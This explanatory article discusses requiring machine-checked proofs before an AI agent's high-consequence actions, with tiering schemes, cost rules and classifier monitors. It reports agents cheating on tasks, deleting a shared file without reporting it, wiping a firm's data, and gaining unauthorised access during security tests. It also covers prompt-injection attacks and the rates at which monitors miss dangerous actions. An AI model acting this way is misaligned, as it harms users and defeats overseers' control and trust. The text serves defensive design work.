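# Requiring formal proof only for an AI agent's high-consequence actions

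## What it means to require proof for only some of an agent's actions

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that acts through software tools as well as writing text. The model itself produces only text. Some of it is for people to read, and some of it consists of tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that other software carries out, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. A bad tool call may do damage before anyone sees it, whereas text meant for people usually does damage only if a reader believes it.

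Building on that difference, the hybrid proposal leaves an agent's conversation and minor actions unchecked but lets it make a payment, change infrastructure or move a machine only when a computer has checked a mathematical proof that the action meets a stated safety rule. A program called the gate sits between the agent and its tools and lets a call run only if it meets the requirement. High-consequence actions are those that could cause great harm or that nobody could undo. A tier is a group of actions that face the same requirement, such as no check, a person's approval or a proof.

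A hypothetical small water company uses an agent as its office assistant. In one day it answers a customer's question about why her bill went up, reads a pump log, drafts an email to a contractor, pays a supplier's invoice for 4,800 euros, deletes an old database and changes the chlorine dosing level at the treatment works. The answer and the draft are only text, though the customer may act on the answer. Reading the log is a tool call, but it doesn't change the log. The bank may not be able to recover the payment, the database is gone for good unless somebody kept a copy, and the new chlorine level affects the water at every tap in the district. Under the hybrid, the company would let the assistant answer, read and draft without proof, but would require proof before some or all of the other actions.

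Current agents misbehave often enough for the company to care. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems for safety and security, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the share of test runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The worst result that Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes a run in which an agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report. At the best of these rates, an assistant with a hundred tasks a day would cheat a little under once a day. An ordinary office should see less cheating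 than that, because Gray Swan presumably chose scenarios that offer a tempting shortcut. Still, training can lower the rate without guaranteeing that the agent's next call is safe, and that call may involve the chlorine.

### What a formal guarantee is relative to

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) provides the framework in which the proposal is easiest to state. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs can affect the world. The safety specification sets out precisely, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, ideally a proof that outsiders can audit. For the chlorine change, the world model would relate the dose to the concentration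 at each tap, for every flow and temperature the company expects. The specification would require that concentration to stay between a lower limit (enough to kill bacteria) and an upper one (safe to drink). The verifier would accept the new dose only with a proof that covers all of those flows and temperatures.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom and automated attempts to break the system in the middle. At level 9, the verifier has an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold. A formal proof is the case where that bound is zero, but only relative to the world model. If a valve sticks and the model doesn't include sticking valves, the water system can still produce the wrong result even though the proof is valid.

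A calculation in the same paper shows how quickly the guarantee can weaken as steps accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps meets its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound is 97% after thirty dosing changes and 37% after a thousand. Some critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair point, since a written assumption is easier to challenge, but writing it down doesn't make it more likely to be true.

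Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a whole language model, mainly because nobody can write down the theorem to be proved. Dalrymple and colleagues use the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice as a hard case. Whether advice does harm depends on who reads it and on their circumstances, so the world model would have to include almost everything, including people. "Harm" also has disputed edge cases. Requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful would take a reliable way of reading beliefs out of a neural network, which researchers don't have. A measurable proxy for harm tends to stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against it. Better theorem provers don't help with any of this, because a prover needs a statement to start from.

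Even when the statement to be proved is clear, proving it about a neural network can be too hard. Nora Ammann acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the current plan of a British research programme, that it may be intractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable.

Narrow effects are much easier to handle. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can often state safety for a whole system when they cannot state it for the parts. For example, they can formalise what it means for a self-driving car to be safe on the road, but not what it means for its cameras to classify every object correctly. Their list of easy early targets includes a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. A proof about the synthesiser covers only what the machine produces, not who asked for it or why.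 Paying 4,800 euros to a named account is a similarly narrow effect, but explaining a water bill is not.

### Where the hybrid comes from

Under the hybrid, the gate first works out which tier a tool call belongs to. For a top-tier call, the gate writes down the proof obligation, which is the exact statement that must be true of the call before it may run. The agent, or a theorem-proving program working for it, looks for a proof. A proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, checks the result, and the gate runs or refuses the call. The scheme proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues is stricter because the verifier must approve every output. The hybrid drops that requirement below the top tier, so its guarantee covers only the actions that require proof. For example, the water company's assistant may be unable to pay a fraudster but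 still able to write the email that persuades a clerk to do it.

The idea of making the untrusted party supply the proof predates language models. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, a program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient checks the proof before running it. The recipient sets the safety condition and does not need to know who wrote the program. This works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker, so people can inspect the one component that everybody has to trust. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the scheme to an agent's individual tool calls.

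The hybrid also draws on the "gatekeeper" of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of high-risk research. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, argues in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) that an evaluator learns something from finding a dangerous answer but very little from finding none, because users will try prompts that the evaluator did not. His gatekeeper would be an AI system built for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid, to keep an autonomous agent within agreed limits. Building it would require AI models that help experts write the world model and the specification, others that search for proofs, and a training process that turns a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. Dalrymple wanted proofs about a whole controller in a narrow domain. The hybrid keeps the narrow scope but takes its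 action-by-action checking from proof-carrying code.

Dalrymple also hoped that if guaranteed systems could defend the world against rogue AI in under fifteen years, and meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn, rival powers might find it rational to agree to use advanced AI only in that form.

The programme has since changed course for two reasons. In late 2025 it abandoned an £18m award for machine-learning research and put the money into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had meant the programme to pay for now seemed likely to emerge without its funding. The second reason is that Ammann, who now directs the programme, judges that timely international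 consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so her May 2026 thesis focuses on making society more resilient instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has a £59m budget and invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs while a red team attacks the results.

This both helps and hinders the hybrid. Faster AI progress should make proofs easier to produce, and Ammann's list of possible applications includes water and wastewater operations. But ARIA now backs the tools without planning on the world agreeing to require them, as it once did.

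### Three different things that go by the name of proof

The invoice example shows how much the word's meaning matters. Suppose the water company caps its spending at 20,000 euros a month, and the bank may add a fee of up to 20 euros to any payment.

In the strictest sense, a proof is a **checked theorem about one call**. In the design of Ciliberto and colleagues, the gate itself forms the statement to be proved from the agreed constraints, a model of each tool and what the agent can see. The agent answers with a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. If the company has already spent 15,000 euros this month, the statement is that 15,000 + 4,800 + f is at most 20,000 for every fee f between 0 and 20, which is true and easy to prove. If it has spent 15,190 euros, a fee above 10 euros would break the cap, so the statement is false and the gate will accept no proof, even if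 the bank would in fact have charged 5. The result is the same if the agent is confused, hijacked or working for somebody else.

With a **decision procedure verified once**, engineers write a program that answers yes or no according to fixed rules, prove once that it applies them correctly, and then let it judge every call without further proof. LeanGuard uses this approach. The agent need not prove anything, but Ciliberto and colleagues object that such a program can enforce only rules simple enough to decide on the spot. Somebody also has to show that the rules together enforce the specification. For example, a rule that allows any payment under 5,000 euros would approve the invoice five times in a month, for a total of 24,000 euros, even if the monthly cap were 20,000.

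The loosest sense of "proof" is a **signed record of what somebody approved, and on what evidence**. Software collects the relevant facts, such as a check of the supplier register and the finance manager's consent, and seals them with a cryptographic signature. He and Yu (2026) build a careful version of this in *Cognitive Admission Control*, and acknowledge that a valid signature establishes where a claim came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that the claim is true. If the manager approved a forged invoice, the record of her approval would still have a valid signature.

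A company buying "provable" safety for its agent should therefore ask which of these it is getting. The strict hybrid requires a theorem about the call. A more relaxed version would accept a verified decision procedure, provided somebody has also proved that its rules imply the specification. A signed record is useful for auditing and assigning blame, and may well stop bad actions, but it is not a formal guarantee.

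### Whether anyone has built it

The published systems described here either sort actions into tiers or require formal proofs, but none does both. Some company may have an unpublished system that requires a proof for actions in the top tier.

He and Yu come closest to requiring proof for only some actions. Their policy separates consequential operations from lightweight ones, which need only ordinary authorisation. An agent that wants to switch a service over to a backup database must produce evidence that the backup is up to date and separate evidence that the old database can no longer accept changes. Repeating the first kind of evidence cannot replace the second. In 390 local trials of their prototype, 120 actions went through and none caused the kinds of harm they had modelled, but He and Yu do not present this as a failure rate for real deployments. However, their gate requires evidence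 and a signed certificate, and they deliberately keep general theorem proving out of the decision because a general prover might never finish.

Other systems classify actions, then refer some to a person or block them. *AIRGuard* (2026) can ask the user about an ambiguous action and may isolate or block a high-risk one. *AgentTrust* (2026) has five risk levels and sends actions marked "review" to a human or a secondary policy. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues well for putting a hard barrier before the highest-risk actions. If a harm is irreversible and larger than a firm will tolerate, detecting it afterwards is not enough, so the firm must either withhold the permission or route the action along a separate path with its own authorisation. That argument does not require the barrier to be a formal proof.

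Ciliberto and colleagues' system has no tiers and requires a proof for every tool call. In their worked example, a travel agency's agent must keep to a 2,000-euro budget and send a passport only to the right consulate, and the proofs shown are one line each. If proofs for trivial calls are that short, exempting those calls saves little computing. Tiers do save labour, because somebody has to write a formal model of each tool behind the gate and a specification for what it may do. Under the hybrid, the water company would need these for its payments, databases and dosing pumps, but not for its email drafts.

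## Which actions are serious enough to need a proof

The water company must choose which of its assistant's tools are worth modelling formally. The list may be short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude rated 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version, and Claude judged each call without seeing the calls around it. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer. Most such emails do no harm, so irreversibility can't be the only test.

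### Six criteria, and where each fails alone

An action is reversible if whoever took it can put things back as they were. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, including all emails and purchases. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that relies only on reversibility. Before each call that changes something, the gate looks for calls that would undo it. Each undo step has a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a refund minus a cancellation fee scores less, and an effect on the outside world scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks the original call if that score is below 0.8.

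On simulated customer-service tasks, the gate improved average results in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and business. In retail it kept refusing returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want, and gpt-oss-120B's average score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The airline results were better, but a version of the gate that refused nearly every change did about as well there as the full one, so the careful scoring may have added little to plain refusal. Judging actions by reversibility also overlooks harm done before the reversal, since the water company can reset a chlorine dose in a minute but people may already have drunk the water.

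Size of loss is the harm done if the action is wrong. A transaction's amount is a bad measure of it. Moving two million euros between the company's own accounts risks very little, whereas 4,800 euros paid to a fraudster is lost. An agent can also lose a large sum through many small payments.

Counting the people or systems affected helps to judge actions whose effects can't be measured in money, such as a change to the water supply. But the count doesn't show how badly each person is affected. A newsletter can reach 40,000 customers without harming any of them, while cutting off one household's water could kill someone on home dialysis.

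Disclosure to outsiders matters because it can't be undone. Restoring a backup doesn't help once a stranger has seen a customer's address. But some disclosures are harmless, such as the company publishing its tariffs. Harmful disclosure can also look like reading, since an agent can leak an address by putting it in the URL of a web page it requests.

An action has legal effect if it changes somebody's rights or duties, as filing a tax return does. Correcting it may require the consent of an authority or the other party. Used alone, this criterion would include buying a box of pens, which creates a contract, but not the chlorine dose.

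Amplification means enlarging what agents can do later, for example by creating further agents or granting credentials. The act itself causes no loss, so a test based on size of loss would miss it. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, had stored an access key created to manage web domains. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the key could also delete live storage, and a coding agent used it to wipe a large part of the firm's data in nine seconds. An agent that starts a helper able to read only the same files amplifies very little.

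### Weighing harm against the cost of proof

Suppose that an unverified action of some type is harmful with probability p and then causes a loss L, net of whatever the company can recover. The expected loss per action is pL. A proof requirement stops a share r of the harmful actions, which cuts the expected loss to p(1 − r)L, but it costs c per action. That cost includes computing, a share of the labour of writing the model and specification, and the damage from good actions that the gate wrongly blocks. The requirement pays for itself when

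p × r × L > c.

The six criteria mostly concern L. A reliable recall procedure at the bank lowers it, and a large number of affected customers raises it. The guide's other criteria, such as the agent's confidence and the novelty of the action, concern p.

The 4,800-euro invoice can serve as an example, with invented numbers. One payment in a hundred is harmful, because the invoice is a duplicate or a forgery or because somebody has hijacked the agent, and the bank recovers nothing. The specification requires a registered supplier, an amount that matches a purchase order and a total under the monthly cap. Requiring a proof that payments meet these conditions would stop 60% of the harmful ones, so p × r × L is 0.01 × 0.6 × 4,800 = 28.80 euros. Finding and checking a proof costs 10 cents in computing. The payment model costs 6,000 euros a year to write and maintain, or 6 euros for each of 1,000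 payments. The gate also wrongly blocks 2% of payments, at 40 euros each in staff time and late fees, which averages 80 cents per payment. So c is 6.90 euros, and the company should require the proof. With these numbers, the break-even payment is 1,150 euros. Once the company has paid for the model, covering one more payment costs only 90 cents, and the break-even falls to 150 euros.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the draft email to the contractor has a 2% chance of causing 200 euros of trouble, for example because the contractor brings the wrong part. A proof could establish little more than that the recipient is on a list, so r is 5%. That makes p × r × L 20 cents, so even a proof that cost one euro wouldn't be worth having.

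An action can score low under the rule because it is harmless or, like the email, because a proof wouldn't help. Suppose that one email in a thousand would trick a clerk into changing a supplier's bank details, at a cost of 50,000 euros. The expected loss is 50 euros per email, which is more than for the invoice, but nobody can write "this email does not mislead" as a theorem, so r is close to zero and the email still scores too low to need a proof. The company needs some other control for such actions, usually a person, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human reviewers as less reliable the more requests they have already handled. A proof checker doesn't become less reliable this way, which favours proof wherever r is high.

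*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar rule for an agent that can hand a decision to a person. The agent should hand it over when its estimated chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the person's labour cost to the cost of an error. Rearranged, that is pL > c, the same rule with r set to 1. The result assumes that the agent estimates its own reliability correctly, and any systematic bias in that estimate raises the expected cost. I would add that p is also hard to trust because a hijacked agent may report whatever confidence suits the attacker.

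Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, show that the stakes alone can change the right decision. For example, an agent with a sixty-day-old shipping address, recorded with a confidence of 0.72, should use it unchecked to send printed documents. Before sending something valuable, it should confirm the address, and decline if it can't. Wang and colleagues also prove that a check has no value unless its result could change what the agent does. Proving that a payment meets a specification is therefore useless if every payment would meet it. In their tests, a gate that chose checks according to each action's stakes used 33.9% fewer resources for checking than a fixed policy with the same information. The measured rate of harm at the gate stayed at zero, but the gate let only 44% of actions proceed.

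The value of p also varies along a chain of actions, because later actions build on earlier mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accounts for this spread of errors in its formula for how much human review an agent needs. In its low-stakes example, the harm from one unreviewed action is only a third of the cost of a review, but the cheapest policy still reviews about a fifth of actions.

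### Harm that is rare and beyond repair

Expected loss works tolerably for invoices, because a company pays thousands of them and can count the bad ones, but it works badly for the chlorine dose. Suppose a disastrous dose would cost 20 million euros (another invented number). The expected loss per change is 2 euros if the chance of disaster is one in ten million, and 2,000 euros if it is one in ten thousand. The company can't tell from its records which of these chances is closer to the truth. After a thousand changes without an accident, it can say with 95% confidence only that the chance is below about 0.3%, so the expected loss could be as high as 60,000 euros.

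Comparing average costs also ignores whether the company would survive a loss. A certain cost of 2,000 euros and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing 20 million euros have the same expected value, but only the second can bankrupt the company, and no later saving compensates for deaths. Failures aren't independent either. Agents that run on the same model share its mistakes, and an attacker who takes over an agent will choose the most harmful action available.

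Wang and colleagues partly address this with a second test. Their gate lets an action proceed only if the expected loss is under a limit and the probability of a loss above that limit is under a ceiling. The ceiling catches actions whose expected loss is low only because disaster is rare. But someone still has to estimate that probability, and for a disaster that has never happened, the estimate will be little better than a guess. In such cases, it is more defensible to require a proof regardless of p × r × L.

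Even a flat rule may be too permissive for the actions with the highest stakes. Wang and colleagues show that when a check can be wrong, the agent should decline to act above a certain level of stakes, even if the check finds no problem. For example, suppose that a fact on which an action rests has a 5% chance of being false, that the check is right 95% of the time, and that declining costs 50 euros. If the check finds no problem, the chance that the fact is false drops to about 0.28%, so the agent should still decline if a mistake would cost more than about 18,100 euros. Proof checkers hardly ever err, but the world model behind a proof can be wrong, so the company may have to bar the agent from the highest-stakes actions altogether.

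### Reversibility Classes

Published schemes mostly sort actions by kind instead of estimating probabilities. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a very simple scheme in a Microsoft system for agents that use a web browser alongside a person. Each type of action has one of three labels. The system runs actions that are never irreversible, such as scrolling, without asking the user, and asks before those that are always irreversible. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", because it can open a menu or place an order, so a language model decides for each click whether to ask.

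Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes, each with a suggested policy:

- R0: the call changes nothing outside the agent. The agent acts alone.
- R1: the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. It acts, then notifies somebody.
- R2: a known further step, such as a refund, leads to an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost. The agent asks, or spends from a budget agreed beforehand.
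- R3: recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access rights, credentials and physical equipment belong here. The agent asks every time.
- R4: nobody can recall or compensate for the result. The agent never acts alone.

A call belongs in R1 only if somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A call's most serious effect decides its class, and any call that the classifier doesn't recognise goes into R4. The scheme therefore accounts for disclosure and amplification but not for the size of the loss or the number of people affected, and Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes are no substitute for judging severity.

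Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4. The protocol lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these labels with their own classes for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. The makers' labels implied a more serious class for 85 of these and a less serious one for 33. Ten tools in R4 were labeled read-only.

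That doesn't prove the makers wrong, since the new classes are also unreliable. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148, 75 matched the draft, 67 were more serious and six were less serious. Only one of the 31 tools drafted as R1 kept that class. Sufi is a co-author and saw the AI's suggestions first, so the review wasn't independent, but it suggests that people are too quick to believe they can undo something.

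Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on office and customer-service tasks. In 949 of the runs, a tester had planted malicious instructions in material that the agent read. Forty-seven attacks succeeded, and the researchers could identify the responsible tool call in 29 of them. Their gate would have stopped all 29, whereas a simple rule that stops writes and allows reads would have stopped 18. The gate would have stopped the other eleven only because it treats a web request to an unapproved address as a possible leak once an agent has read data.

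The extra protection added only nine stops across 1,209 ordinary runs, but the number of stops was already high. The gate would have stopped the agent 1,904 times in those runs, or about 1.6 times per run. If every stop required a proof, the company would need models for many everyday tools.

### Twelve action classes for financial firms

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a finer list for banks and similar firms. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. The classes run from harmless to dangerous:

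| Class | Kind of action | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or look up | Not applicable |
| A2 | Analyse or calculate | Not applicable |
| A3 | Draft for a person | Full |
| A4 | Recommend or prioritise | Full |
| A5 | Write to internal records | Reversible |
| A6 | Commit internally, such as closing a case | Partial |
| A7 | Communicate with outsiders | Hard to reverse |
| A8 | Transact within bounds, such as blocking a card | Partial |
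| A9 | Move funds | Irreversible |
| A10 | File with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 | Change access or infrastructure | Irreversible, and adds further risk |
| A12 | Create agents or grant them credentials | Amplifying |

Each agent has a list of permitted action classes and a list of prohibited ones, and a firm can compare both with the permissions its systems grant. The table ranks most classes by how reversible their actions are, but the top classes are there because of their legal effect and amplification. Transfers of 50 euros and 50 million euros are both in class A9, so the firm must also record other features of the agent, including its impact on customers and markets, how many people it affects and how sensitive its data is.

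Hsu and colleagues don't propose formal proof for any class of action. A company could require it starting at A9, but that would exempt messages to customers. The exemption is sensible for a notice about opening hours but not for one that wrongly tells a town its water is safe to drink. The rating of A1 is also questionable because it leaves out data leaks. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the attacks that got past the simple rule did so through web pages that the agent appeared only to be reading.

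### Tiers computed from a tool's effects

Both of those schemes require somebody to class each tool by hand. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) computes the class instead. L3M is open-source software from Amazon researchers for running agents, written in the proof language Lean. Programmers build its tools from a fixed set of effects, such as writing a file, fetching a web page or starting another agent, and each effect has a declared limit on how far L3M can undo it. A tool's least reversible effect determines its class. A tool that only reads is "jail", one whose changes L3M can undo is "tame", one whose changes L3M can undo for the agent but not for outsiders who saw the result is "feral", and the rest are "wild".

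As an exception, L3M counts a tool as tame even when nobody can undo its effects, if tokens limit the reach of all those effects, because a person has already approved that reach. L3M issues these tokens when a person gives an agent access, and the agent can't make them itself. A token can name, for instance, the web hosts the agent may contact. By default, tame tools run without review. A machine-checked theorem shows that, under the default settings, a tool whose effects are neither undoable nor limited by tokens always goes to review. L3M won't start if a programmer declares a tool more reversible than its effects allow.

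The exception leads to a disagreement with the financial classes. L3M treats starting another agent as tame, while Hsu and colleagues put it at the very top of their list. Both positions make sense in their settings, because Eisenach and colleagues have proved that a new agent never starts with more authority than its parent, and a bank whose agents pass credentials around has no such proof. But the tame tier doesn't measure the size of the possible loss. As Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that can read a secret key and may push files to an approved server can push the key too.

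Computed tiers are also coarse. A tool that runs arbitrary commands is classed as wild even when the command only searches text, and calls to it made up a quarter of all calls in the tests where it was available. On 37 command-line tasks, an agent with the command tool and no review had a pass rate of 41.7%, compared with 27.0% when it had only tools that needed no review. The agent therefore kept about two-thirds of its pass rate without any wild calls, and a company would be tempted to relax the rule to recover the other third.

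### Why a tool's name is not enough

The arguments of a call can matter more than the tool. A payment tool can send 5 euros or 5 million, and a database tool can read a table or erase it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore let rules lower the class for particular arguments, but only for forms known to be safe. A command can lack alarming words and still be unsafe. In SQL, the usual database language, a command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

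How serious an action is also depends on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page is harmless at the start of a session but could leak data after the agent has opened the customer database. Several agents can also divide the work so that no single step looks serious. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, another that builds a transaction and a third that submits it, and they classify the three steps as a whole.

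Undoing an agent's action can also erase changes that other people made afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. In all four versions of the test, this removed the second writer's work along with the agent's edit. Merging the versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but when both edits changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for someone to resolve. Deleting a database table that the agent had created returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but also deleted a row that someone had since added.

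An action's class can depend even on the interface the agent uses. When the PocketOS agent deleted the firm's storage, the cloud provider, Railway, offered a 48-hour undo for deletions made through its dashboard but none for the same deletion made through its programming interface, which the agent used. Railway recovered the data and then extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). That change made the same command much less dangerous, so a class assigned the week before would have been out of date. This is one reason it matters who keeps the classes current.

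### The water company's six actions

None of these schemes covers a water company, so the classes below apply their definitions by analogy.

| Action | Reversibility Classes | Financial classes | L3M | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the billing question | R4 if a tool sends it | A7 | Text, so no tier | No |
| Read the pump log | R0 | A1 | Jail | No |
| Draft the email | R0 or R1 | A3 | Tame | No |
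| Pay the 4,800-euro invoice | R3, or R4 if the money is gone | A9 | Wild, or tame with approved payees | Yes |
| Delete the old database | R4, or R1 with a tested copy | Nearest is A11 | Wild | Yes, unless deletion is delayed |
| Change the chlorine dose | R3, then R4 once people drink | Nearest is A11 | Wild, or tame within set limits | Yes, always |

The billing answer shows the problem with judging actions by reversibility alone. A scheme that counts every message to an outsider as irreversible would put the answer in the same class as a destroyed database, even though the answer would probably do little harm and a proof could hardly reduce that harm. Reading the log needs no proof either, as long as the agent can't then send the contents to an unapproved address. The email is exempt only while it is a draft. If the assistant could send it, the company would want a person to review any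 email that mentions bank details.

With the invented numbers, the invoice easily passes the cost rule. Its L3M tier is less reassuring, because a token naming the approved payees would make the payment tame and let it run without review, even if the invoice was a duplicate.

Database deletion is harder to decide. The company may delete only a few databases a year, so the cost of a formal model would be spread over very few actions, and the cost rule might reject it. The company would also have to model the backup system to prove that a complete copy exists and that nobody has changed the database since it was made. Delaying every deletion by 48 hours is cheaper and probably better, as long as somebody uses that time to check that nothing still depends on the data. If the provider offers no delay, the company should require the proof or have a person do the deletion.

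The company should skip the cost rule for the chlorine dose and require a proof every time, with the permitted range written into the specification. It should also keep a separate limit in the dosing equipment, which would hold even if the model behind the proof were wrong.

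## Who decides how an action is classified

A gate requires a proof only for actions in the top tier, so whoever assigns the tier can remove the requirement by choosing a lower one. If somebody at the water company marks the dosing pump's control tool as read-only, the assistant can change the chlorine level without a proof, however good the proof checker is. The classification authority is the person, body or program that decides which tier an action belongs in. Staff soon complain if it puts an action in too high a tier, because that holds up their work, but too low a tier is much harder to notice because it causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

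### The agent itself

Having the agent classify its own actions takes the least extra work, because it is present at every call and already has the user's request, its own plan and the files it has opened. But it also has a strong incentive to choose a low-consequence class, since training rewards it for finishing tasks and a check gets in the way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why OpenAI has a separate model review its coding agent's riskier requests.

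A model's answers about risk are a poor guide to what it will do. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models released between 2023 and early 2025 on 328 recorded runs in which an agent had done something risky with simulated tools, such as deleting files from a full disk without checking whether they mattered. When given a general description of the situation and asked whether the action was risky, the models said yes more than 98% of the time. When shown the full record of the run, they recognized the risk 78.2% of the time on average. When placed in the same run just before the risky step and left to continue, they acted safely in only 13.3% of cases on average.

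These numbers exaggerate the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have passed both question tests, and the last test used only situations in which some agent had already gone wrong. When a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed a general description of each proposed action and sent back the ones it judged risky, the share of safe runs rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, compared with 55.2% when the agent's own prompt included safety instructions. A company therefore gains by having a separate model judge the agent's actions, even if that model is another copy of the same one.

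Newer models still misjudge their own situation. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In July Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had discounted or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model accepted that its target was a real company, but assumed without checking that the exercise covered it.

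Anthropic then showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, each piece of evidence without the preceding work. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the model had been during its task. In a simulated repeat, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

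Problems in a tier system start with exceptions. Suppose the water company exempts changes to a test copy of its dosing controller. If the agent decides which controller it is dealing with, the same kind of reasoning could lead it to treat the real one as a test copy. The gate should identify the controller from the address and credentials in the call. The agent's judgement is still useful for requesting stricter checks than the rules require, because a mistake there only leads to an unnecessary proof.

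### A separate classifier model

Some products already use a second model to decide which of a coding agent's actions may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in which the agent can read files, and edit those in its project, without review, while a classifier judges most other actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. Some evidence supports this precaution. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. The auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

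OpenAI's Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, a sealed area where the agent can work freely. The sandbox's boundary therefore determines which actions are reviewed. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed, and the reviewer refused seven of the other 720.

A classifier's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but not the target, scale or risk of the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with planted commands and a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

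| Classifier | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial data leaks (Anthropic) | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after improvements (Anthropic) | 7% |
| Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% |
| Auto mode | 1,053 planted commands (Anthropic) | 11% |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions (Anthropic) | 17% |
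| Auto mode | Deliberately ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% |

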